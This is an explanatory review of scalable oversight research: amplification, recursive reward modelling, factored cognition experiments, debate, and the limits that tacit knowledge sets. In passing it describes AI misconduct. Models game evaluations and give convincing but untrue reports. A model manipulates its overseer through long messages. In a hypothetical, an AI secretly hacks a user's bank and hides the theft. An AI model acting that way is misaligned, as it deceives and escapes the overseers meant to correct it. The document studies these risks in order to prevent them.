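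This seems right for an email or a news summary, which a reader can judge in a minute, but less clearly right for a long novel or a subtle legal opinion, on which critics disagree. Still, the optimists need an example of a model doing well for reasons other than feedback, and writing isn't a clear one.

Bowkis and colleagues' broader objection is that a developer who trains a model on an easy task can't measure whether the skill transferred to a hard one if she can't evaluate the hard one. Suppose she wants a model to design experiments that reveal whether an AI system is honest, and trains it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't measure honesty, the model can become excellent at predicting their results and still be no use for designing better tests. Developers face the same measurement problem when they train models for long-range forecasting.

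Transfer could still work despite this objection, but nobody could be sure that it had. To gain confidence, Bowkis and colleagues suggest developing a theory of generalisation that can predict when a skill will transfer, or finding better ways to judge the hard task, such as debate. They also propose practising on stand-ins, such as tasks that an expert can judge but a layperson can't. An expert in employment law could then check whether training supervised by laypeople had produced sound drafts. This would be useful evidence, but it might not carry over to tasks that nobody can judge.

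How much this matters depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A shop could reasonably let an agent haggle over office chairs based on good results in other tasks, because a few bad deals would reveal the problem at little cost. A parliament would want more evidence before adopting a model's redesign of the pension system.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) shows what partial transfer might look like. Agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers and did all the engineering, but in both case studies the original authors rejected the results. Writing and running code is mostly a crisp task, while deciding what a result means or whether it is worth having is much fuzzier. Two cases can't establish that this difference explains the rejections, and researchers may be especially strict about work on their own questions. But someone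 who checked only whether the code worked would have overrated the research.

### Rewarding how a model reasons

Training usually rewards a model's output, and poor reasoning can still produce an answer that people like. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, propose training the reasoning habits that people associate with wisdom. They define wisdom by its use on problems that resist exact analysis, for example because the goals conflict or nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. Most lawmaking and much negotiation involve such problems.

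On their account, people handle such problems with many rules of thumb, which often conflict. "Look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both good advice at times. Wisdom lies largely in managing these rules by noticing what one doesn't know, looking for other perspectives, and recognising when a case is unlike earlier ones. In one of their examples, a leading cardiologist consults a junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history.

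Johnson and colleagues doubt that anyone could write out all the rules of thumb, because they vary so much between fields. They expect models to pick these up from experience and from other people, as humans do. The management habits are fewer and more general, so developers might be able to train them directly. They could teach a model to recognise when a habit is appropriate and then carry it out. They could also have the model state both its strategy and its answer, and reward it only if the combination is right.

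Suppose the baker asks an AI adviser whether to accept the supplier's offer but hasn't said whether she needs the money this month. The right strategy is to notice the missing fact, and the right answer is to ask about it. The adviser would get no reward if it said it needed more information but recommended accepting anyway, or if it asked about the money while claiming to know enough already.

This has an advantage over rewarding results, because a judge can see that the adviser should have asked without knowing how the dispute will end. It could also let a model draw on some of the mediator's tacit skill, since the model can learn when to seek her judgement without her having to explain it. But Johnson and colleagues propose the method without reporting an experiment, and someone still has to decide which strategy was right. They suggest comparing the model with what a wise person would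 do, or scoring how acceptable its explanations are. Both depend on a fallible judge, and a model could learn to sound humble without being so, as other models have learned to sound complete.

They also acknowledge that models often invent explanations that don't match how they reached an answer. Rewarding the stated strategy might therefore change what a model writes about its reasoning more than it changes the reasoning itself.

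Recognising the limits of one's knowledge is probably the best habit to start with, because developers can partly check it on tasks with clear answers. Proper scoring rules already reward it in forecasting, and researchers could test it in unfamiliar fields where experts know the answers. It is unclear whether the habit would transfer to a question like pension reform, but a model that could tell when it was likely to be wrong would be easier to supervise.

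## Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling

Iterated amplification, unlike rubrics and transfer, is meant to improve the human overseer's judgement by letting her delegate parts of a question to copies of the model she is training. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or designing a transit system. One person can't do these tasks or reliably judge whether a model has done them well. The overseer could wait to see how a transit system turns out, but each example would take about ten years.

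Suppose she has to choose between two transit designs. She can ask which would be more useful, what each would cost and what might go wrong. She can then split these questions further. To compare construction costs, for example, she can ask what similar projects cost and how each design differs from them. Copies of the model answer the small questions, and she uses their answers to reach a verdict. If that verdict is better than the one the model would have given alone, the model can learn from it.

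### How the loop works

Call the person H and the model X. Training runs four processes at the same time:

1. H takes a question and asks X a subquestion. She reads the answer and asks another, up to a fixed number, then answers the original question. The software records each of her decisions.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to imitate her, both in choosing subquestions and in combining the answers.
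3. H′ takes over her role and works through many more questions with copies of X.
4. X learns to give the resulting answers directly, without splitting the questions.

The last step, called distillation, makes X a better assistant, so the next round of combined answers is better too. X then learns from those.

X starts out answering at random, so H can answer only the questions she could have managed alone. Once X learns to answer these, H can handle slightly harder questions by splitting them into ones X has learned, and X learns those as well. If all goes well, X ends up approximating a huge team of copies of H, each doing a small part of the work. X doesn't have to work through the same steps as the team. Christiano and colleagues point out that it may learn to treat a problem as a whole, which is often more efficient. So the finished model could have a skill that nobody can put into words,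 even though it learned from answers that people assembled piece by piece.

The loop uses no outside reward. AlphaZero, the chess and Go program, also improved by learning from a slower and stronger version of itself, but the rules of the game determined who had won. In amplification, the only standard for a good answer is how H chooses subquestions and weighs the replies. If she cares more about reliable trains than cheap ones, X should learn this from her judgments. This makes the method suitable for tasks without agreed criteria, but it also means that X will learn any mistake H makes consistently, and nothing in the loop will reveal it.

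OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) assumes that a person can break a task into clear smaller parts and can do very small pieces herself, such as deciding whether one line in a computer log looks suspicious. The split doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of the model X working together do only 10% better than one, X still has something to learn.

### Five puzzles and a simulated person

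Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five mathematical puzzles with known answers. In one, X gets a rule for shuffling 64 items and has to work out where an item will be after, say, 16 shuffles. H can ask where the item will be after 8 shuffles, then where an item in that position will be after 8 more. In another, X has to find the shortest route between two points in a network.

No people took part. A short program played H and split each question by a fixed rule. When it asked for a basic fact, such as where one shuffle sends an item, it always received the correct answer.

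X learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained directly on the correct answers, although each question took about twice as much computing. Amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program that stood in for H, compared with tens of millions of correct examples for ordinary training, because splitting a question is much easier to learn than answering it.

This is good evidence that the loop can work without an outside reward, at least when the smallest questions have reliable answers. Errors could otherwise grow quickly. Suppose each answer depends on two answers from the level below and is right only if both are. If the bottom answers are right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, accuracy falls to 98% one level up and about 72% after five levels. If the bottom answers are right 90% of the time, accuracy after five levels is about 3%.

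In the shuffling puzzle, accuracy on the easiest questions quickly reached nearly 100%, so answers to harder questions could reliably build on them. Policy questions rarely have such certain answers, though an overall judgement of a transit system can still be right when a few of the smaller judgements behind it are wrong. Christiano and colleagues say their experiments provide no evidence on whether people can break interesting real-world tasks into parts.

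### Imitating the overseer or winning her approval

In these experiments, X learned to imitate the answers that the overseer reached with her assistants. Alternatively, X could learn to write answers that the overseer and her assistants score highly. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares the two approaches.

A model that imitated perfectly and had unlimited training would give the same answers as an enormous tree of people consulting one another. This makes it easier to judge whether to trust the result, because we can ask what those people would do. But if a task requires a flash of insight that the tree can't reproduce, the model won't have it either.

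Training on approval could go further, because people can often recognise a good idea that they wouldn't have had themselves. A mediator might recognise the right phrase for a settlement when she sees it, even if she couldn't have written it or explained why it works. However, training on approval rewards the model for anything that seems right, whether or not it is. Hubinger adds that if a bad idea takes a long time to fail, the training will look more successful than it is. Bad laws usually take a long time to fail, so approval is a particularly risky signal for lawmaking.

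### Assistants that help to judge

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed a version of the approval method called recursive reward modelling. Developers first train an assistant on a task that people can judge unaided. The assistant then helps people evaluate the work of a second, more capable model. People's ratings train a reward model, which scores the second model's work. The second model can later help people evaluate a third, and so on.

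Leike and colleagues give the example of a model that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the prose. They argue that most educated people could help in this way, though few could write a good novel.

The method relies on evaluation being easier than production, as it often is in mathematics. Finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take an enormous amount of computing, but anyone can quickly check a proposed trip. Leike and colleagues accept that the assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer may be as hard as finding it, and suggest also asking for an explanation. The assumption also looks doubtful for laws. A legislator can read a bill much faster than she could write one, but to judge it she has to predict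 its effects, which was also the hardest part of designing it.

The evaluation also has to cover everything that matters. If nobody assesses some aspect of the work, training can push that aspect in any direction. For example, when Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on rubrics that mostly rewarded completeness, its medical answers became less accurate. Leike and colleagues suggest having one model propose how to split an evaluation and another look for what the split leaves out.

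Leike and colleagues don't know whether errors accumulate in recursive reward modelling. A slight bias in the first assistant could distort the ratings that train the second, which would then be less help in training the third. If developers can keep such errors within bounds, they can base their trust in each model on their trust in the previous one, as in a proof by induction. Leike and colleagues also leave aside whose preferences the system should learn. That may not matter much for a novelist's assistant, but it matters for lawmaking because legislatures exist largely to settle whose preferences should count.

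### People who each saw a fragment

Amplification requires that hard problems can be split into pieces that someone can handle without seeing the whole. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, called this idea factored cognition and tested it by having people, rather than machine learning systems, do the work.

In the first experiments (Ought, 2018), groups of 7 to 10 people mostly answered reading questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. Each person usually had 90 seconds to work on one piece of a question. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the groups at least an hour or two, so they finished only a few in their one-hour sessions. Ought thought the groups could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice, and called factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

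In another experiment, people tried to solve mathematical programming problems in relay. Each person worked for ten minutes, then left notes for the next. They made 281 attempts at 40 problems and solved 4. It isn't clear how much the relay contributed to the low success rate, because some participants couldn't have solved the problems alone either. In the discussion of *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, one participant recalled receiving ten pages of notes with no clear next step. The participant made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

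Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains why the organisation then turned from splitting up the work to splitting up its evaluation. If experts can already produce good answers, people only need to tell the good answers from the bad, not rebuild them from small pieces. In the new experiments, a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to choose between two experts' answers about a music review. Both experts had read the whole review, but one was trying to mislead her. When the judge asked a follow-up question, another judge had to decide which expert's reply to believe, and could ask more questions. One tree of questions grew to 42 subquestions and ran for over two months without reaching an answer. Ought said it hadn't yet shown that the method worked reliably.

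In the last, simpler experiment, an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and built a short argument for the claim from subclaims and quotations. Another expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge then saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The system accepted a claim only if every step passed. The table shows the results from Ought (2020).

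| What the judges assessed | Correct verdicts | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 8% | 100% |
| The claim with quotations | 65% | 36% | 82% |
| The claim with subclaims and quotations | 69% | 42% | 91% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right about 51% of the time, so the arguments seem to have helped. But the researchers chose the rules for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the data, and picked a different rule for each row. In the last row, the rule was roughly to reject a claim if even one judge put a step below 23%. With another reasonable rule, the same judgements led to the correct verdict 59% of the time, and only 60% of the accepted claims were true. The results also don't show that longer arguments worked better than short ones.

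Judges disagreed widely about individual steps and were too trusting. On most steps, their average estimate was above 50% even when the claim was false.

Some errors came from seeing only part of the review. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats", which made them sound like teenagers. Other parts of the review made clear that they were young adults, but no short quotation was enough to show this. The system also rejected some true claims because the evidence was spread over whole paragraphs.

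Ought ended these experiments in late 2019 and began building tools for forecasters. The arguments were short and the judges had little training, so the results are weak evidence about what factored cognition could achieve. Today's models could fill many of the participants' roles in seconds, so trees would no longer take months to finish, but speed alone wouldn't help a judge notice what is missing from the fragment she sees.

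### Summarising books from the bottom up

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) tested a similar idea with a language model and real human ratings. Software cut a book into passages, and a model based on OpenAI's GPT-3 summarised each one. The software then joined about a dozen summaries for the model to summarise again, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book.

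People wrote example summaries for the model to imitate, and compared pairs of the model's own summaries to train a reward model. At each level, they judged a summary only against the text it condensed, so nobody had to read the whole book. Having them read whole books first would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

People took about a third as long to compare two summaries as to write one. After the first several thousand written examples, comparing was the better use of their time, which favours scoring over imitation for this task.

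For the final test, the researchers chose 40 popular books from 2020 that the model hadn't seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the others from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, and over 15% got a 5. Its average rating was still well below that of the summaries written by people.

Summaries of whole books were rated lower than any of the individual steps, because mistakes built up along the way. A model trained only on the opening passages of books and the first summary that combined them did about as well as one trained on every level. The model's skill therefore carried over well from small pieces to whole books, and people's feedback on the larger pieces added no measurable benefit.

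Some mistakes were hard to avoid when the model saw only one piece of the text at a time. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that he means for a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worry about themes that build slowly. Small signs of resentment between two characters might be too minor to mention in any chapter's summary, and would then be missing from the summary of the book.

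Current models can read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need to summarise it this way, but the people rating the summaries still can't read every book. The experiment also cut up the text by a fixed rule, which avoided the major difficulty of working out how to split the task.

### Supervising an ordinance on night deliveries

None of these experiments tried amplification on negotiation, compromise, lawmaking or foresight. To see how it might work for a small law, suppose a city wants quieter nights and has a model draft an ordinance to limit deliveries. One draft bans lorries over 3.5 tonnes from unloading within 50 metres of a home between 11 pm and 6 am. A council official has to score it with help from AI assistants. She starts with five questions and splits each in two.

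| Question | Smaller question | Can she check the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Who is affected? | How many homes are within 50 metres of a loading bay? | Yes, on a map |
| | How many residents do deliveries wake up? | Partly, from complaints and noise readings |
| How would firms adapt? | Does the draft let them use smaller vans instead? | Yes, by reading it |
| | How many would do so, or deliver during the school run? | Not before the ordinance takes effect |
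| Does it conflict with existing law? | Does it contradict a particular statute? | Yes, by reading both |
| | Has the assistant found every relevant statute? | Partly, by searching for others |
| Can the city enforce it? | Does the draft give someone the power to issue fines? | Yes, by reading it |
| | Would anyone be on the street at 3 am to do it? | Partly, from staff rosters |
| Is it fair? | Who would pay more or lose work? | Partly, by asking shops and drivers |
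| | Should they bear that cost so that others can sleep? | No, this is a value judgement |

At first, she would answer most of these questions herself. The assistants would learn the easy ones, such as counting homes, and could later take on a whole question, such as who is affected. A model that imitated her might learn that she always asks about the school run when a rule changes delivery times.

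In the imitation version, the official and her assistants would write an ordinance together, and the main model would learn to produce the same text in one step. In recursive reward modelling, the model writes the drafts and the official scores them. Suppose she marks each draft out of 10 on each of the five questions and weights the marks by importance. A second draft allows lorries of any size but limits the noise they make at the nearest window.

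| Question | Weight | Lorry ban | Noise limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on residents | 0.30 | 8 | 7 |
| How firms would adapt | 0.25 | 4 | 7 |
| Fit with existing law | 0.15 | 9 | 8 |
| Enforcement | 0.15 | 8 | 4 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | 5 | 6 |
| Weighted score | | 6.70 | 6.55 |

The lorry ban wins, and training on many such scores would make similar drafts more common. But the ban's mark of 4 for how firms would adapt depends on an assistant's guess about how many would switch to smaller vans. If the mark were 3, the ban's score would fall to 6.45 and the noise limit would win. The noise limit would also win if the official moved 0.05 of the weight from enforcement to adaptation. Even if she checks many of the facts carefully, the result still depends on a guess and a choice of weights.

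The model would also learn to exploit any consistent error in the evaluation. If the assistant always underestimated how many firms would switch to vans, the model would learn to write more weight limits. If nobody asked about hospitals, a draft could stop their overnight oxygen deliveries without scoring lower. A second assistant could look for missing questions like this one. AI help would probably be most useful here, because a missing question is often hard to think of but easy for the official to recognise as important once someone raises it.

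The guess about vans needs evidence from outside the loop. The city could try the ordinance in one district for three months, or test the assistant on similar rules in other cities where the results are known. With enough such cases, it could use a proper scoring rule to train the assistant's forecasts. The last question, about fairness, can't be settled by observing an outcome. The assistants can list who would gain and who would lose, but if the official makes the final judgement, the model will learn her idea of fairness. The council could use residents' votes instead, but it would then have to decide how much weight to give the night workers' votes, since they are outnumbered by the people trying to sleep.

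An experienced official may also sense that shopkeepers will resent and ignore the ordinance, without being able to say which of the ten smaller questions this concern relates to. She could lower the total score, but the model would then have to work out the reason from the lower number alone.

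## Tacit knowledge that cannot be broken into parts

The council official's hunch that shopkeepers will ignore an ordinance doesn't belong to any one of her subquestions. Translation is a simpler case of the same problem. Someone who has read thousands of English phrases alongside their French versions learns to translate, but she may be able to use this knowledge only by reading a sentence and noticing what comes to mind. If ten assistants with this skill each translate two words and none reads the whole sentence, none of them is using the skill.

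Some of the loss is easy to repair. An assistant who sees only "the bank" can't tell whether it means a place for money or the side of a river, but she can ask whether the sentence mentions water. It is much harder to list questions that would reveal that a sentence is sarcastic or slightly too formal for its speaker.

The computer engineer Wei Dai suggested this example as a problem for amplification. Paul Christiano, who led the work that proposed amplification, accepted that some human abilities can't be split up. He proposed to go on splitting tasks anyway, and expected translations to get worse. After enough splitting, the system might have no knowledge of French and be able only to recommend that the user consult a dictionary. In a passage that Dai quotes in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Christiano calls what remains an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only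 to the billion most common questions.

A billion is smaller than it sounds, because a writer with just ten plausible choices for each word could write a billion different nine-word sentences.

### Why small questions are safer

Christiano accepted this loss because he was worried about manipulation. A long message might contain an argument clever enough to persuade a well-meaning overseer to sabotage the work. Adding more overseers doesn't help if they are all copies of the same person, because an argument that persuades one will persuade the others. A short question leaves much less room for such an argument.

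To make this more precise, he defined the complexity of a question *Q* as

*k*(*Q*) = −log *µ*(*Q*),

where *µ*(*Q*) is the probability that a person would come up with *Q* if she picked a question at random. With logarithms to base 2, a question with one chance in 1,024 has a complexity of 10 bits. A manipulative question would probably need careful wording, so people would rarely hit on it by chance and its complexity would be high. If the simplest questions in the system are all less complex than the simplest attack, each person sees only safe questions. An attack on the whole group then has to be more complex than an attack on one person.

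Amplification works only if splitting a question makes it simpler. In Christiano's definition of complexity, half the time the person picks a question by thinking of a larger one and choosing one of its subquestions. A subquestion therefore has low complexity if many larger questions lead to it. For example, someone might ask when an event happened because they want to know whether it helped cause the Great Depression, or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu.

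Suppose every question splits into 16 subquestions. Each subquestion then gets at least half of 1/16, or 1/32, of the larger question's probability. Since 32 is 2⁵, this adds at most 5 bits of complexity, which the subquestion must offset by being less specific. The table shows what happens to a question with a complexity of 40 bits.

| Equally likely questions that lead to the same subquestion | Complexity of the subquestion |
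|---|---|
| 1 | At most 45 bits |
| 32 | At most 40 bits |
| 1,024 | At most 35 bits |

So this argument guarantees a simpler subquestion only if more than 32 such questions could have led to it, which means each subquestion has to discard about 5 bits of information about the original question.

Christiano thought developers could test whether simple questions are safe. One person could write about 200,000 test questions a year, and a team using software to generate more could check 100 million. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions (about 27 bits) would contain no attack, but unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ (about 100 bits). He didn't know where between the two attacks would begin. He was sure someone would find a better definition of complexity.

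But any definition that works this way will be a problem for tacit skill, because it discards the context that a translator or negotiator responds to. If a buyer answers an offer with "fine", she may be agreeing or taking offence. An assistant who doesn't know which of 32 conversations the word came from can't tell whether she agreed. The group still has the information, but no member has enough of it to use her intuition.

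### An overseer who takes things literally

Dai replied that splitting up a task is itself a tacit skill. The overseer has to understand what the user means, know how to do the work, and be corrigible, which roughly means trying to help the user while keeping him in control. If the overseer sees only fragments, she may become worse at all three. Language is often ambiguous in ways that only a fluent reader notices, so an overseer with a shallow grasp of the language would take requests too literally without realising it.

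In Dai's example, he asks an AI system to make him money and it secretly hacks into his bank, because it hasn't worked out that he would object. Christiano thought this mistake showed a lack of competence and was easy to avoid. The system would be incorrigible if it knew that its user would object and hid the theft to stop him from intervening. Christiano wanted to rule out such behaviour first and let competence improve as the system grew.

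This order makes sense for preventing disasters. But an agent that never works against its client can still negotiate poorly, and losing tacit skill makes it less competent.

Dai asked Christiano to show how he would split up the task of interpreting a sentence that begins "Some of the undisciplined children in his class couldn't sit still". The obvious reading is that only some of the undisciplined children were restless, but the sentence could also mean that the undisciplined children in general tended to be restless.

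Christiano's method tries each way of splitting the sentence in two. For each split, one assistant lists plausible meanings of the first half and another does the same for the second. Other assistants then judge how plausible each combination is, for example by asking what would follow if it were true. This finds the obvious reading, but Christiano thought finding the other reading might require searching a very large collection of text for similar phrases, or going through nearby meanings that a writer could have confused with it.

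The assistants might therefore reach the right answer by doing linguistics instead of hearing how the sentence sounds. Dai pointed out that this could make the task harder to learn. Machine learning could already produce a decent translator from pairs of sentences, but not a linguist who could work out how to translate. Christiano agreed that amplification is practical only if learning all the subtasks isn't much harder than learning the task directly.

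Dai also asked why the system would need people at all, since people who can't use their intuition are "human transistors" carrying out an algorithm that a computer could run. Christiano answered that even someone who sees only a small input can do far more with it than hand-written code can. He thought it mattered more that amplification could turn a procedure that works but is far too slow into a model fast enough to use.

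### Getting the skill from somewhere else

Christiano's main answer to the translation problem was that the system could learn French from outside sources, such as collections of translated text and human translators, instead of from its overseer. It could then store what it learned for the assistants to consult. He accepted that this would have its own risks.

Dai argued that this only moves the problem. If the system shows an outside expert long passages, it may manipulate her and then learn from her corrupted answers. If it shows her fragments, it learns only the part of her skill that works on fragments. His argument is strongest when the system has to question a living expert. The system can't manipulate a record of past translations, although it still has to find the patterns there.

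Without ordinary training, it is difficult to find a tree of small questions that produces good translations. When a customer returns a bad translation, a neural network can adjust all of its internal numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. There is no such procedure for a tree of thousands of questions, and a person looking at one fragment may not know whether it caused the mistake. Christiano suggested adding the mistake to a database that the system consults. He conceded that trial and error is sometimes unavoidable. For example, if someone hides a random electronic circuit in a box, nobody can work out what it does without trying inputs. But he called searching for question trees that happen to work "scary business", because it brings back the usual risks of machine learning.

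Christiano listed relevant skills that people may not understand explicitly or have good training data for, including negotiating treaties, finding compromises that benefit everyone, making laws and anticipating problems five years ahead. If each of these could separately fail to carry over to AI, there might be thousands of such risks.

Dai thought there were fewer, because AI could replace most of these abilities with large-scale reasoning about consequences, better philosophical methods, or learning from historical data. He saw no reason to think evolution had made people especially good at writing laws for large societies, so AI could probably rediscover whatever rules of thumb they use. He was less sure about making deals, which people have presumably done for much longer. Christiano replied that a system without people's rules of thumb might do worse or take longer, even if it could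 eventually work them out.

Later results partly support Dai. In short-range forecasting, AI seems to have made up for a lack of intuition by doing more research, and Liu and colleagues' buyer learned to haggle without copying any human's sense of timing. But a program can score the outcomes of both skills, and neither result shows that people could have assembled the same skill from parts.

### Understanding that none of the parts has

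Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had more basic doubts about splitting up thought. He imagined a series of people who know only arithmetic and work for one day each, long enough to learn some algebra. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that relies on calculus and has no obvious everyday analogy. He suspected they could do it only by running a program that none of them understood.

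That would be a problem for safety as well as ability. In the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages as well as a native speaker by following written rules. Yudkowsky pointed out that such a man can't express his taste when he orders from a restaurant, because he doesn't know what he is ordering. Similarly, a kind official who handles one fragment of a pension reform can't make the reform kinder if she doesn't know what her fragment does.

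Christiano agreed that well-meaning parts don't guarantee a well-meaning whole. But he thought systems become dangerous because something in them is pursuing the wrong goal, and that this doesn't happen by itself. He hoped to start with weak assistants that don't pursue wrong goals, then combine them in ways that don't introduce any. He said the disagreement about ability was over how far people can split up thinking, and he wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks. Ought's experiments tried to settle it, but they were too small and too short to do so.

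Yudkowsky also argued that amplification can take a system only as far as its own judgement would eventually lead, because it gets no outside feedback on whether it is improving. Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as she likes, but he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually. This is plausible for a mathematical proof, but much less so for tacit skills that depend on experience, such as speaking French, which nobody can learn just by thinking.

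### Knowledge that a model has and nobody can check

Christiano later described a broader version of the problem. He calls information accessible if developers can check it, or if a model trained on things they can check would also report it correctly, and inaccessible otherwise. For example, developers can train a model to predict how senators will vote, because they will see the votes. The model may learn a lot about the alliances behind the votes, but nobody can directly check what it says about them.

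People have knowledge like this too. Someone who senses that a colleague dislikes her may have no evidence to offer except that her hunches about people have usually been right. A listener can check her track record but not the hunch itself.

Developers could reward a model for describing the alliances consistently and plausibly. The model might then learn to report what it knows, or to give whatever answer its trainers find most convincing. If the trainers can't check the alliances, a convincing answer will score at least as well as a true one, and may be easier to learn.

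Christiano, who proposed amplification, concluded that amplification and debate probably couldn't make advanced AI safe by themselves, because they would eventually encounter knowledge that splitting questions never produces. He still considered amplification the best concrete plan available, and he didn't think any other approach handled the problem better.

In *Learning the prior* (2020), Christiano explored a way to put what a model learns from data into a form that people can use. Ordinary training stores patterns as numbers that nobody can read. He proposed storing them as written background notes, *Z*. People judge how plausible the notes are before seeing the data. They also judge how likely each outcome *y* would be in its situation *x* if the notes were true. Models learn to imitate both kinds of judgement, and a search looks for the notes with the highest value of

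log Prior(*Z*) + Σ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, *Z*).

People then use the winning notes to make predictions about new cases. With amplification or debate, the notes could grow to the size of a library, because no one person would have to read them all.

Suppose the data are past negotiations and the outcomes are whether buyers accepted the next offer. One possible note is that buyers who ask about delivery are close to agreeing. Another is that buyers are more likely to accept offers made on odd-numbered dates. If people consider the delivery note 90 times as plausible, and the data happen to fit the date note 20 times as well, the delivery note is still favoured by 4.5 to 1, so human judgement has protected the system from a coincidence.

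The same protection can work against tacit knowledge. A real cue may sound as silly as the date note when someone writes it down, and it would then need a lot of data to overcome people's doubts. Other cues may be impossible to put into words, so no set of notes would contain them. The method could still recover some of what experts know but have never said, because it searches for notes that explain what happened and doesn't rely on experts to explain themselves. *Notes on learning the prior* presents the idea as an instructive exercise, not a complete plan for making AI safe.

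### Putting the answers back together

Even if the assistants can answer their subquestions, someone still has to combine the answers. Bowkis and colleagues argue that scalable oversight methods, including amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate, don't yet do this well enough. They were writing about assessing whether an AI system is safe, but their argument also applies to negotiation.

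Existing methods assume a person can answer each subquestion clearly and correctly. But some subquestions will be matters of judgement on which experts disagree, such as how much weight to give an experiment. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting a question is still worthwhile if every piece is easier to judge than the whole, but they don't know how often that is true for the research tasks they have in mind.

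The other difficulty is that the answers are often uncertain in related ways. Suppose the seller paid 60 for the bicycle and has asked for 85, and the buyer says this is too much and turns to leave. If the buyer is bluffing, holding firm earns the seller 25. If not, it earns nothing. Dropping the price to 80 would earn 20 for certain, so holding firm is better only if the chance of a bluff is above 80%.

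The seller starts with even odds that the buyer is bluffing. Three assistants each report a sign that is three times as likely if he is. Even if each assistant judges her own fragment perfectly, the right decision depends on whether the signs are independent. If they are, the odds rise to 27 to 1, or 96%, and the seller should hold firm. But if all three assistants are interpreting the same remark in slightly different words, the odds are only 3 to 1, or 75%, and the seller should concede.

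A person who heard the whole conversation would probably notice that the three signs were really one sign. Assistants who each saw one fragment couldn't know this, and a rule that multiplied their answers would make the seller overconfident. Asking another assistant to look for overlaps would help in this case. But Bowkis and colleagues warn that a group of findings can depend on each other even when no two seem related, so checking them in pairs may not be enough. They suggest borrowing methods from forecasting and engineering safety, where analysts draw networks to show which pieces of evidence depend on which others.

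### When to concede

A decision about when to concede contains some parts that survive splitting and others that don't.

| Subquestion | Can someone answer it from a fragment? |
|---|---|
| What is the lowest price the seller should accept? | Mostly, from costs and other offers |
| How quickly has the buyer been raising her offers? | Yes, from a list of the offers |
| What have similar buyers paid? | Yes, from past sales |
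| Does "I'll have to think about it" mean no? | Only roughly, because it depends on what came before |
| Has the buyer become less friendly since the last offer? | No, because the change appears only across the conversation |
| Should the seller concede now or wait? | No, because it depends on all of the above |

Assistants could do most of the preparation, which would probably help an inexperienced negotiator a lot. They could also make some of the tacit knowledge explicit, for instance by measuring how long the buyer takes to reply. But an experienced negotiator may be responding to a combination of pace, tone and wording that nobody has thought to measure. If each assistant sees only one of these, the combination may go unnoticed.

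Splitting a negotiation into parts could still work if judging a concession were easier than choosing one, but here the two tasks are very similar. Suppose the seller drops the price to 80 and the buyer accepts. To judge whether this was a mistake, someone has to estimate whether the buyer would have paid 85, which is what the seller was trying to sense. A judge without the seller's skill has no better way to estimate it.

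Judging is much easier if the judge knows the buyer's limit, as the program does in a simulated market. In real deals, developers could ask buyers afterwards what they would have paid, although buyers who expect to bargain again have a reason to understate it.

An expert could also judge without this information. She could read the conversation up to the seller's decision and pick the better of two replies, and a reward model could learn from many such choices. But she would need to read the whole conversation, and Christiano wanted to keep long inputs away from the overseer.

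The risk that the model manipulates the expert judging it depends partly on who wrote the text she reads. If the conversation is a record of two people bargaining, and the model only chooses "concede" or "wait", it has very little room to manipulate her. If the model wrote the seller's side or argued for its choice, she would be reading text that training had shaped to win her approval. Developers might therefore preserve an expert's sense of timing by restricting what the model can write instead of what the expert can read. This could work for single moves in a negotiation, but it would be much less useful for lawmaking, where the expert has to read the law the model wrote.

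## Debate: judging by adversarial argument

In debate, an expert judging a law written by one model gets help from a second model, which learns to argue against the law to her. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue about a question while a person decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The debate is zero-sum, and both systems learn from the verdicts through reinforcement learning.

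The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, each system does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues say this has to be tested in each setting, and it may well fail in some. For example, an economist may need ten minutes to explain what is wrong with a false claim about a budget that a politician made in ten seconds.

### One path through the argument

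In their example, two systems debate where to go on vacation. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left that it thinks would change the judge's mind, even if the judge already feels sure, because she might have felt sure about Bali before she heard about the passport.

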